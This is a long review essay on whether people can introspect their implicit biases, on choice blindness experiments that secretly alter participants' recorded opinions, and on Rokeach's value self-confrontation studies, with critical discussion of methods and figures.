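In all of these studies, asking participants to predict their scores on a test of bias hints that there is a bias to find, and they might respond by making their answers sound a little more prejudiced. That could explain the higher average bias in Studies 1 to 3. It explains the closer match with IAT scores less well, because the correlation with the test doesn't change if everyone shifts their answers by the same amount. To produce a closer match, participants would have had to shift their answers by the right amounts and for the right groups.

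Study 4 is harder to interpret. If people were merely obliging the experimenter, the hint must have worked mainly on those who object to prejudice. This is possible, since they may also be the most anxious to answer as a decent person would, and in some circles admitting to a little unconscious bias is more respectable than denying any. Alternatively, the word "biased" may imply a moral judgment. Someone who sees nothing wrong with preferring her own group may notice the preference but not think of it as a bias. The question would then measure partly what people feel and partly whether they disapprove of it.

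### What a more biased answer means

Suppose the Italian teacher first rates her warmth towards native and immigrant pupils at 80 out of 100 each. She then predicts her IAT score, and afterwards lowers her rating for immigrant pupils to 65. Her ratings alone don't show why. She may have known all along that she felt less warmth towards immigrant pupils, and stopped hiding it. She may have switched from reporting what she thinks of the children to reporting what she feels when she first sees a foreign name. Or she may have decided that the coolness is her real attitude (adoption), and perhaps also that it is justified (condoning).

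Some of the usual gap between what people say and how they score on the IAT comes from people hiding their attitudes. Jason Nier tested this in *How Dissociated Are Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes?* (2005) with a version of the "bogus pipeline", a technique in which experimenters convince people that a machine can detect their true attitudes, so there is no point in lying. Nier used the IAT as the lie detector. Questionnaire answers were related to IAT scores only among participants who believed that the test would expose their real racial attitudes.

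Nier's result can't establish that all of the change came from people admitting what they already knew about their feelings, though that is the natural reading. A person who believes in the machine may instead wonder what it will detect, search her feelings for it, and sincerely report her guess. This is plausible because people sometimes accept such a machine's results even when they are false.

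Fear of exposure could also have affected Hahn and Gawronski's participants, who were predicting their scores on a test they might have expected to take. Study 6 makes that fear less likely to be the main cause, because people can attend to their reactions without expecting a test of them.

Independent evidence supports the interpretation that people are reporting a feeling. In *Distinguishing Automatic and Controlled Components of Attitudes from Direct and Indirect Measurement Methods* (2008), Kate Ranganath, Colin Tucker Smith and Brian Nosek asked people separately about their "gut reactions" and their "actual feelings" towards gay people. The gut reactions were more negative and more closely related to scores on implicit measures. So people can give two different answers, but they have to choose between them when a questionnaire has only one scale. An exercise that draws their attention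 to the gut reaction could change which answer they report.

This fits Hahn and Gawronski's results better than the alternatives do. It explains why attention is enough, and why stated preferences moved towards each person's IAT score. It also explains how people with strong non-prejudicial goals could admit more bias, since they can report the feeling and still disapprove of it. The teacher who says 65 may be telling the researcher about a reaction she doesn't intend to act on.

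However, the six studies measured stated preferences and admissions of bias, neither of which measures values. Study 4 used goals to separate people who responded to the exercise from people who didn't. A participant who admitted to more bias might have become more committed to equality, become less committed, or not changed, and her answers would not show which.

### When people treat a gut reaction as an opinion

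In *Associative and Propositional Processes in Evaluation* (2006), Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen offer a theory of what happens between a reaction and a stated attitude. When someone sees a person or a name, it activates associations that produce a quick pleasant or unpleasant feeling, whether or not she thinks the associations are accurate. She then turns the feeling into a statement, such as "I dislike immigrant pupils", and checks whether it is consistent with her other beliefs. If it is, she bases her judgment on it; otherwise, she has to give up either the statement or a belief that conflicts with it.

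The teacher might find that she is considering three statements:

1. I dislike immigrant pupils.
2. Immigrant pupils are a disadvantaged group.
3. It is wrong to dislike people who belong to disadvantaged groups.

She can't comfortably hold all three statements. On this theory, an egalitarian usually dismisses the feeling as a basis for judgment and reports that she likes the pupils. The feeling may not change, so it can still affect her IAT score. But she could also restore consistency by deciding that immigrant pupils aren't really disadvantaged, or by giving up the third statement and deciding that there is nothing wrong with disliking them, which would be value revision.

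The theory thus predicts that people will report their gut reactions as attitudes unless they accept both the second statement and the third. Someone who thinks prejudice against disadvantaged groups is wrong, but doesn't think a particular group suffers discrimination, has no contradiction to resolve. In three studies published in 2008 as *Understanding the Relations Between Different Forms of Racial Prejudice*, Gawronski and colleagues found that the relationship between automatic and stated prejudice did depend on this combination of beliefs. But the studies compared people who already differed in their goals and beliefs, and did not follow anyone through giving up a goal or belief.

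The theory also describes an easy way for the teacher to resolve the contradiction. She can replace "I dislike immigrant pupils" with "I feel uneasy when I see certain names, and that isn't my opinion of the children", which is consistent with the other two statements. This lets her acknowledge the reaction without adopting it as her view. An instruction to attend to one's spontaneous reactions almost suggests this wording.

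In the first experiment of *Who Owns Implicit Attitudes?* (2015), Erin Cooley, Keith Payne and colleagues led some participants to see their automatic reactions to gay men as their own, and others to see them as having nothing to do with who they are. The first group's stated attitudes matched their automatic reactions more closely than the second group's did. How people interpret a reaction therefore affects whether they turn it into an attitude, as Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory would suggest.

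Cooley and colleagues conclude that a sense of ownership can turn implicit bias into explicit prejudice. But if owning an automatic reaction brings people's reported attitudes closer to it, those with warm reactions should report warmer attitudes and those with cold reactions colder ones. The correlation between reactions and reported attitudes could then rise without the group becoming any more prejudiced on average, although the warning still applies to people with cold reactions.

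In Cooley and colleagues' other two experiments, owning a reaction went with a closer match between it and the person's stated attitude, but mainly among people with high self-esteem. This was true both when the researchers measured ownership and when they manipulated it. A plausible explanation is that people who think well of themselves assume their reactions are probably sound, while people who think less of themselves can accept a reaction as theirs and regard it as one more fault. If so, a person needs to both own a reaction and trust it before it becomes her stated attitude. Trusting a reaction looks rather like endorsing it, but the experiments measured attitudes towards gay men, not whether participants thought their reactions ought to guide them.

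Attributing a score to the surrounding culture lets people admit less, but if they are told that it shows who they really are, those who accept this may come to believe that they simply are prejudiced. An advantage of Hahn and Gawronski's attention instruction is that researchers can ask people to notice a reaction without first settling where it came from.

### Why people are surprised by results they can predict

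Ratliff and Smith noted that IAT results surprise many people, which is odd if people can forecast their scores. In *Tell Me Your Biases*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Cologne, Gödderz (2023) tries to explain how both can be true.

Part of Gödderz's dissertation reports studies that she published with Hahn in 2022 as *Biases left unattended*. They considered three explanations for why people are surprised by feedback about their racial bias. The feedback might be worded so harshly that it shocks people. People might only pretend to be surprised, because a decent person ought to be. Or people might have biased reactions that they could notice but seldom do. The results favoured the third explanation, because people were surprised by the feedback until they paid attention to their biased reactions. Gödderz calls such reactions "preconscious", meaning that people can notice them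 if they pay attention, just as they can feel the pressure of their shoes once someone mentions it.

A visitor to the Project Implicit website who is surprised by her result therefore can't treat her surprise as evidence that the test is wrong, because it may be right about something she had never paid attention to.

Gödderz also distinguishes "introspective awareness", a person's ability to sense and report her automatic reactions, from "social calibration", her ability to label those reactions using the conventions of the people she is compared with. Participants who accurately predicted the pattern of their scores still underestimated and mislabelled the results.

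An invented example shows how this is possible. Imagine that the teacher takes three IATs about different groups of pupils:

| Group | Predicted D | Actual D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (none) | 0.5 (moderate) |
| B | 0.2 (slight) | 0.6 (moderate) |
| C | 0.3 (slight) | 0.7 (strong) |

Her predictions correlate perfectly with her scores because she knows which groups she is more biased against and by how much. But she gets the label wrong every time, and the feedback would probably upset her. Her mistake is about what "moderate" means on this test, which nobody could learn by introspection. Some apparent denial in studies of feedback could be disagreement about how much bias a label describes.

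### Whether people can see these biases at all

The prediction studies grew out of a challenge to the belief that the IAT measures unconscious attitudes. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Hahn, Charles Judd and colleagues had people predict their results on five IATs, which compared White people with Black, Latino and Asian people, adults with children, and ordinary people with celebrities. Participants were surprisingly accurate, even though their ordinary stated attitudes were only weakly related to their scores.

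It made no difference whether the researchers had described implicit attitudes as people's true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture. Cooley and colleagues found that how people interpret a reaction does affect whether they report it as their attitude. Together, these results suggest that people can sense a reaction equally well under either description, but that the description affects how they later interpret it.

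Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 replications in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, and participants could predict the pattern of their scores in every one. Hahn either conducted or closely supervised all 17, so they are weak evidence of what an unconnected laboratory would find. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extended the result to other implicit measures and other ways of asking for the prediction.

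Researchers still dispute how people make these predictions, and whether they pass Nisbett and Wilson's test of predicting better than an outsider could. An American who knows that most White Americans score as preferring White people, and that almost everyone likes children, could predict much of her own pattern without consulting her feelings. Hahn and colleagues therefore compared people's own predictions with what others expected, and found that participants had some insight into their own responses beyond what they knew about people in general. In the study of gender stereotypes, Rahmani Azad and colleagues also found that people's predictions for themselves were more accurate than those of randomly chosen others.

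Researchers can also weaken the influence of general knowledge by asking about something on which society has no strong view. In *Awareness and Calibration*, about a hundred people predicted their IAT scores for baked goods. The correlation between a person's predictions and her scores averaged .41, but the median was .59, because a minority of people predicted very badly and pulled the average down. Participants had no well-known social prejudice to guide their predictions, but they knew which baked goods they liked, and they could have predicted quite well by assuming that their automatic reactions resembled their stated ones.

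Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi examined the question of method in a much larger project, *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes: Large-Scale Investigations of Mechanism and Scope* (2023). Their eight studies, with about 8,000 people, partly supported Hahn's group. People predicted their implicit attitudes towards a wide range of things far better than outsiders who knew only their demographic details. But accuracy varied a great deal between people and topics, and some of it came from cues such as participants' own stated attitudes. Morris and Kurdi thought people might be using both real introspection and inference.

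To separate the two, researchers need a case in which inference gives the wrong answer. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2024) reports four studies, with 4,448 participants, that created such a case. The researchers taught participants new attitudes in the laboratory, and arranged the learning so that implicit and explicit attitudes shifted in opposite directions. Participants had no background knowledge to draw on, and anyone who assumed that her automatic reaction matched her stated one would be wrong. Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes were either unrelated to the actual attitudes or accurate only among those whose implicit and explicit attitudes agreed.

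The same researchers later published a larger set of eight experiments, with 6,794 people, as *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* (2026). They used the IAT and an evaluative priming task, which measures how fast people classify good and bad words just after seeing the thing being evaluated. Participants often predicted that their implicit attitudes had shifted in the opposite direction from the real change.

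An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports these effects in standardised units. Explicit attitudes moved by 0.59 and predictions by 0.37 in the same direction, while implicit attitudes moved by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Across individuals, predictions and implicit attitudes were related at 0.30, but nearly all of this came from people whose explicit and implicit attitudes agreed, among whom the figure was 0.35. Among people whose attitudes conflicted, it was 0.06.

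In *The Explicit Anchor*, Nudler, Morris and Kurdi propose that people start from the attitude they would state and then adjust it in light of whatever else they know. The figures in the earlier paper are compatible with this, since the average prediction lay about a quarter of the way from the explicit attitude to the implicit one. But they are also compatible with predictions that simply track explicit attitudes with a lot of noise.

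*A Patchier Picture Still* reports that the philosopher Jules Holroyd had already argued that people know their implicit attitudes only by "observational" awareness, that is, by inferring them from their behaviour. The paper replies that people in Hahn's studies predicted their performance on the test before they could observe it. This reply isn't strong, because people can also predict from past experience, as when someone expects to be nervous at the dentist next week because she remembers the last visit. Kurdi and colleagues' results show that people also rely on their stated attitudes, which they know before the test.

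Some evidence points the other way. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, a conference poster, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) studied 204 people. They showed some of them an unfamiliar stimulus thirty times, too briefly to notice, and never showed it to the rest. Only the people who had been shown the stimulus accurately predicted their implicit evaluations of it, even though they knew nothing about it from which to infer those evaluations. But repeated exposure often also increases the liking people report when asked directly, so they may still have based their predictions on that liking. The people who were never shown the stimulus may also have had hardly any reaction to predict.

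The experiments with invented attitudes also have an important limitation, because the attitudes were new. A teacher who has felt slightly uneasy at foreign names for twenty years has had thousands of chances to notice it, and people may learn to recognise a familiar feeling more easily than one that formed minutes ago. Kurdi and colleagues have shown that accurate prediction need not come from introspection, but not that people who predict their reactions to real groups are only guessing.

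The design of the IAT doesn't settle whether people are unaware of their biases either. Gawronski (2019) points out that people don't have to be aware of what an implicit measure measures, because researchers infer it from their performance, and that many claims of unawareness rest only on this. People may still be aware of it. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed research on attitudes in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and judged strong evidence for unawareness "surprisingly scarce". The 2026 experiments appeared after that review and are some of the best evidence for unawareness so far, though only for laboratory attitudes.

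The dispute affects what an admission of bias shows. If people sense their reactions, a teacher who looks at a photograph, notices some discomfort and says "I suppose I am biased" has found out something about herself. If they infer them, she may have reasoned that she is biased because most Italian teachers are. Her conclusion would probably be true, since most of the teachers Alesina and colleagues tested had such an association. But a teacher without one could reason the same way and confess to a bias that she would not show on the test.

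The evidence is also weakest where the teacher most needs it. Her stated attitude conflicts with her IAT result, and people in that position could barely predict their own reactions in the laboratory experiments. Hahn and Gawronski's participants did better than this would suggest, because predicting brought their stated preferences closer to their scores. Attention can apparently reveal some long-standing biases, but it is less clear that a teacher who looks carefully and finds no bias can conclude that she has none.

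## Believing false reports about one's own attitudes

A teacher who has no automatic association with immigrant names, but confesses to one because most of her colleagues have it, believes something false about herself. Psychologists can deliberately cause similar mistakes. They ask people for a choice or an opinion, secretly swap it for one the person did not give, and ask for the reasons behind it. They call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". When someone gives reasons for the swapped answer as if it were their own, the researchers know the report is false because they have the person's original answer from a few minutes earlier. An IAT score does not give them that certainty.

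In the first experiment, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of these switches at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

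### A survey that changes its own questions

People might care little about which stranger's face they prefer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore applied the method to moral opinions. They approached people walking through a park and recruited 160. About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. The trick works as follows:

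1. A participant rates 12 statements, spread over two pages on a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One of them says that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden as a means to combat crime and terrorism. Suppose she marks 8.
2. That statement is on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When she folds the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip sticks to a patch of stronger glue and stays there.
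3. She turns back to the first page. Her 8 is where she left it, but the statement beside it now says that surveillance ought to be *permitted*.
4. The experimenter asks her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of them reversed, and checks each one with a question such as "so you do agree that...?"
5. Afterwards the experimenter asks, in increasingly specific terms, whether anything seemed odd, and finally shows her the slip.

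| Statements | Noticed at the time | Reported only afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Topical issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. The missed reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People missed 31 percent of the reversals even when they had marked a 1 or a 9, and those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than the others. People who did notice usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

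Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer.

A person can have an opinion and still fail to check a page against it, so missing the reversal does not show that these people had no real opinion to begin with. Hall and colleagues resist that conclusion too, because it would mean that half of Swedes have no opinion on the most visible moral questions of the day. They are also reluctant to blame the questionnaire, which was much like any other. The study could not show whether the reversal changed anyone's opinion, because participants learned about the trick straight away.

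### How far political attitudes moved

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling participants that some of their answers had been altered. The first experiment had 140 participants and the second, a replication, had 232. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy proposals, such as returning Swedish schools from local to state control, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter and could press a button to change any of them. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint, to a random place between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.

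Half the participants, chosen at random, only read out each answer and said what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. Everyone rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

Participants accepted 51.6 percent of the altered answers in the first experiment and 49.6 percent in the second. When they rated the accepted proposals again a few minutes later, 73 and 67 percent of their ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view. After a week, 41 and 47 percent were still on the opposite side. For unaltered proposals, between 11 and 17 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint.

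The researchers' combined model of both experiments gives these average movements towards the false answer, in points out of 100:

| Altered answers | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, only read out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected, only read out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected and explained | 3.9 | 1.7 |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the false answers, because participants tended to accept them where they had been less sure of their original answers. In the first experiment, their original confidence averaged 56 out of 100 for accepted answers and 70 for corrected ones. A fairer estimate compares all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered answers, since the software picked at random which to alter. On that comparison, a false answer moved people by 12 or 13 points within minutes. After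 a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

The effect of giving reasons needs the same caution. Among accepted answers, explaining added about 10 points, which Strandberg and colleagues treat as a main finding. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of them (53 against 44 percent in the first experiment, and 56 against 46 in the second), although these differences were not significant in the full analysis. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not significant in either experiment. Having to explain may therefore reinforce a false answer in people who accept it while helping others notice it.

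When people accepted a false answer as their own, how long they talked made no difference to how far their attitudes moved. But among people who eventually corrected an answer, those who had spent longer on it ended up slightly closer to the false position. The researchers had the informal impression that these participants had often begun arguing for the false answer before they realised it was wrong.

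### Replications and a recent challenge

Teams outside Sweden have found that people accept altered answers, but not always that their wider judgments change to match. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, found that voters detected at most 22 percent of altered replies, and some also shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated this before an Argentine election with 56 people in person and 3,106 online. Online participants accepted 55 percent of the altered answers. But when the researchers told them that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, only 5 percent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a control group with unaltered answers. None of the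 in-person participants changed theirs.

The American results are similar. Before the 2016 presidential election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, then shifted many of the more partisan answers towards the middle. In New York, people corrected only 12 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and 94 percent justified an overall score by which they were usually classed as open-minded. They still rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as the control group did. In an online version with 498 people, overall views of the candidates also didn't change.

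The newest replication, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written responses. It sometimes then showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91 percent of 200 such swaps. Yet 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of their explanations described the merits of the response they had actually chosen. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

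Such cases suggest that people may notice more than they mention. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people who chose between photographs. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Each person saw eight switched pictures. The researchers later revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs. With colour photographs, participants identified 115 of the 138 switches they had let pass. With black-and-white faces, they identified 20 of 68. Their pupils also widened at switched pictures whether or not they had objected. Many said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, or that the switches were part of the experiment.

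Some participants may have worked out the switches only afterwards, and eight switches give people more chance to become suspicious than two. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that participants who said nothing believed the altered answers were their own. In Argentina, too, people were less confident in altered answers they didn't correct than in comparable unaltered ones (74 versus 80 out of 100). Hall and colleagues had wondered why, if people have moral gut feelings, the reversed statements didn't feel wrong, but perhaps they did feel slightly wrong.

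The idea that participants noticed the false reports but didn't say so explains the shift in political attitudes less well. A participant who privately knows the tablet is wrong has no obvious reason to give a different answer on paper a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that these participants changed their minds when they saw an acceptable alternative, and that their memory of the original choice then faded. That could well happen, but a false report would still have started the change.

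### Why a false record can persuade

According to the self-perception theory Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they say and do, much as they would learn someone else's. They rely on this most when they have no clear inner sense of the attitude. A man asked whether he likes jazz may think of the concerts he has been to and infer that he does. A completed survey is also past behaviour. If a person believes she marked "disagree", she has some reason to think she disagrees, whether or not the survey record is accurate.

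She first has to believe the record, and it is often sensible to do so. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that she marked "agree", the page says "disagree", and she thinks that paper surveys get one answer in a hundred wrong. The probability that she really marked "disagree" is then

(0.2 × 0.99) ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96

If she thinks computers get one answer in ten wrong, the figure drops to 0.69. If she was 99.9 percent sure of her answer, it is only 0.09, even on paper. The lower figure for computers matches the American results, where people corrected 12 percent of altered answers on paper and 41 percent on a computer. Strandberg and colleagues point out that people have seen many software errors but have never seen answers change by themselves on a paper form. The online participants were also told to look over their answers, which may explain part of the difference.

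Believing the record does not oblige her to agree with it, since she could decide that she had made a slip. Self-perception theory supplies the step from "I marked this" to "this is what I think". Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people later combine the record with what remains of their original view:

new rating = (1 − *w*) × original rating + *w* × false rating

where *w* is the weight they give the record. Take someone whose 75 became a 25. A shift of 20 points, about the average for people who only read out an accepted answer, means that *w* is 0.4. The 30 points of those who also explained it give 0.6. A week later the weights would be about 0.2 and 0.4. The equation describes the results neatly, but the researchers did not test it against other models, and almost any explanation would put the new rating somewhere between the two answers.

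Weak prior attitudes are part of this account. People corrected extreme and confident answers more often, as Bem's theory would predict. But weak attitudes can't be the whole explanation, because participants' views were fairly stable until they saw a false record of them. Their unaltered answers hardly changed over the week.

The change in attitudes might instead come from a wish to seem consistent. Someone who has just told an experimenter that she opposes a policy may not want to contradict herself on the next form. This could be why explaining an answer had more effect than reading it out, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out. *The right face at the wrong place*, which lists several explanations for changed preferences after false feedback, reports that people's general preference for consistency did not seem to affect whether they detected the false feedback,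 but this doesn't show whether it affects how much their preferences change afterwards.

People may also persuade themselves. A participant who tries to explain why schools should stay under local control might think of a good argument and change her mind about schools because of it. Her ratings would look the same if she had only inferred from the report that she must have opposed the policy all along.

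### What agreement with a report is worth

Since every altered answer was false, these experiments give some idea of how well a person's agreement indicates that a report is accurate. In the Argentine online study, people let stand about 93 percent of their unaltered answers and 55 percent of the altered ones. If half of a set of reports were true and people responded to them at the same rates, the chance that a report was true given that a person agreed with it would be 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.55), or only 63 percent, up from 50 percent before she responded. Her objection would be stronger evidence, since the chance that a report she objected to was false would be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.07), or 87 percent.

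Detailed reasons are weak evidence that a report about someone's attitude is accurate, because people also gave detailed reasons for answers they had never chosen. A shift in the person's attitude towards the report that lasts a week is weak evidence too, since false answers had the same effect. A false report can become partly true by changing the attitude it describes, so a questionnaire given afterwards would seem to confirm it. To check whether a report was accurate, researchers need evidence it could not have influenced, such as answers or conduct they recorded beforehand. Hahn and Gawronski's studies are less open to this problem because participants' stated preferences moved closer to their IAT scores without anyone telling them those scores.

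The Argentine percentages would not apply to reports of shameful motives. People reject invented bias scores partly because the scores are unwelcome, so their objections are weaker evidence about accuracy. A reversed opinion on school funding does not threaten anyone's self-respect, and "open-minded" is a compliment. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that Americans might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

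Sauerland, Schell and colleagues (2013), in *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, altered people's answers about their own past rule-breaking. Participants missed only 14.9 percent of the changes when the interview came right after the questionnaire. Shame may have made them alert, but people can also check an answer about stealing a bike against their memory of what they did, which they can't do with a position on surveillance. In a second experiment, the interview came a week later and participants missed 36.5 percent of the changes, which suggests that memory matters.

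An altered survey also has an authority that most reports about hidden motives lack, because the person believes she wrote it herself.

There is even less evidence about values. People missed reversals of general moral principles about as often as reversals of topical issues, so abstraction alone does not help people notice a reversal. But Hall and colleagues did not ask participants afterwards what they thought of those principles, and the later experiments that included follow-ups concerned specific policies. In Argentina and the United States, altered answers did not change people's overall view of the candidates. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that future work study values, and ask whether people who argue for false beliefs about their values could become more altruistic, fair or patriotic.

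## Showing people conflicts among their own values

Milton Rokeach began experiments on value change in 1966, and unlike most of the researchers described so far, he measured people's values before and after. In his method, value self-confrontation, experimenters tell people that their own ranking of values may reveal something unflattering. In the usual version, university students who ranked freedom far above equality are told that they may care a lot about their own freedom and not much about anyone else's.

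Psychologists usually made people feel inconsistent by getting them to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. In 1971, Rokeach explained that his method was instead meant to make a person aware of contradictions that already existed "below the level of his conscious awareness".

### The freedom and equality message

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, lists the steps of Rokeach's main study there. Slightly condensed, they are:

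1. Each student ranks 18 values as guiding principles in life. The list includes freedom ("independence, free choice") and equality ("brotherhood, equal opportunity for all").
2. The student guesses how Michigan State students rank the same values on average.
3. The experimenter shows the real averages for 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggests that students are much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.
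4. The student compares this table with her own ranking.
5. She says whether she sympathises with the civil rights movement and whether she has taken part in it.
6. A second table compares students by their answers to that question. All groups rank freedom high, but opponents of civil rights put equality near the bottom, and activists put it above freedom.
7. The experimenter suggests that the opponents are indifferent to other people's freedom, while the activists want freedom for others too.
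8. She compares her ranking with this table as well, and then marks which of her 18 rankings she is satisfied with.

The control group only ranked their own values.

This is weak evidence of a hidden motive. The label on the questionnaire doesn't specify whose freedom it means, and a student could put freedom first because she wants it for everybody. When McLellan let some students interpret the tables for themselves, one explanation they gave was that White people don't care about equality because they already have it. That is also unflattering, but it explains the same numbers differently, and nothing in the tables rules it out. The experimenter was offering students a hostile interpretation of their ranking, which they could believe or not.

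### What changed, and for how long

Rokeach tested the students again after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. The table shows how many places each value had risen on average, out of 18, at the first and last of these follow-ups:

| Value | Three weeks: message | Three weeks: control | 15–17 months: message | 15–17 months: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.91 | 0.68 | 2.68 | 0.32 |
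| Freedom | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.22 |

At the last follow-up, the 176 students who had heard the message and the 147 who had not differed by 2.4 places on equality, enough to move it from eleventh to between eighth and ninth. That is a modest shift for one student, but it followed a single session held more than a year earlier.

Attitudes changed later: at three weeks, students who had heard the message were no more favourable to civil rights than before, but at the two later tests they were more favourable than the control group. McLellan also reports that researchers observed the students' behaviour outside the experiment for up to 21 months. Students who had heard the message did things related to equality, such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, more often than those who had not.

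An earlier study by Rokeach is less impressive. After three weeks, equality had risen by 1.72 places among students who got the full message, but it had also risen by 0.79 in the control group, so less than one place of the gain can be due to the message. Equality rose by 1.47 in a third group, which got a shorter message without the table on civil rights activists and opponents. Three months later, this group showed no change in their attitudes to Black people or equal rights. The table may therefore matter more for attitudes than for the ranking of equality.

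An effect that lasts more than a year is unusual for a single session. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that one challenge can be enough if the person thinks hard about the value and connects it with many situations in their life, and that repeated challenges in the same direction also help. McLellan notes that campuses of the time encouraged both freedom and equality, so students may have met the same argument repeatedly. But the control group lived on the same campus, and equality rose by only a third of a place in their rankings. If the campus sustained the change, the session must first have made students more receptive to its influence.

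### Dissatisfaction with oneself

Rokeach thought the message worked by making students dissatisfied with themselves. On his theory, a conflict bothers people only when it is between their picture of themselves and something they do or value. For example, a student who thinks of herself as fair-minded notices that she ranked equality twelfth, feels uncomfortable, and ranks it higher. She does this rather than decide she isn't fair-minded because her picture of herself is more central to her than any one value.

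The theory therefore predicts that self-confrontation can change values only in ways that protect or improve a person's self-image. On this theory, someone who learns she has been selfish may come to value equality more, but will not conclude that selfishness is fine.

The claim is hard to test without knowing how people see themselves, and McLellan admits that research on the method, including his own, had not tried to measure this. Researchers assumed that most students thought of themselves as democratic and tolerant, which made failures easy to explain away. McLellan describes an experiment in which Waddell adapted the method for Black students at a southern university. The message said that students who ranked "a world at peace" first were unrealistic and cared too little about the oppression of Black people, and it urged them towards a "black value system". Their rankings differed from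 the control group's immediately afterwards, but not three or six weeks later. Waddell took this as a weakness in the theory. McLellan replied that the students may never have thought of themselves as opposed to peace, and so had no conflict to resolve. That could be right, but if researchers infer people's self-image from whether their values changed, no result can count against the theory.

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, designed a better test. All his students had ranked equality between 13th and 18th. This low ranking should have conflicted with how one group saw themselves, but not with how the other group did. Both groups went through a self-confrontation designed to raise their ranking of equality. Five weeks later, the ranking had risen significantly in the first group but not in the second.

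This supports half of the prediction. It suggests that the message works on people who already want to be egalitarian and leaves others where they were. But nobody in the experiment received a message designed to lower their ranking of equality, so the result can't show that values never move that way. Careless ranking could also explain the result. A student who describes herself as egalitarian but ranks equality 15th may well have ranked carelessly, and she would probably rank it higher the next time even if nobody had confronted her. A student who sees no conflict in the low ranking is more likely to have meant it. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to show that self-described egalitarians who rank equality low don't raise it later without the message.

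### Taking the message apart

Self-confrontation gives people at least three things: a look at their own values, information about other people's, and the experimenter's interpretation. McLellan tried to separate them. He had 300 White students rank their values, randomly assigned them to five groups three weeks later, and retested them four weeks after that. All but 13 completed the study. To disguise the study's purpose, he told them at the last session that he had revised the questionnaires in response to their comments.

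One group received the whole message, and three others each received it with one part missing. Students in the control group ranked their values and saw the averages, but the experimenter didn't draw attention to any particular value. The figures below show how many places higher each group ranked the two values at the end than the control group did, after McLellan adjusted for the groups' starting rankings.

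| What students received | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Own ranking, others' rankings, interpretation | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Others' rankings and interpretation | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Own ranking and others' rankings | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Own ranking and interpretation | 0.28 | −0.20 |

The full message significantly raised both freedom and equality. When it left out the student's own ranking, the rise in freedom was still significant, but the rise in equality was only marginal. When it left out the other students' rankings or the interpretation, neither value changed much.

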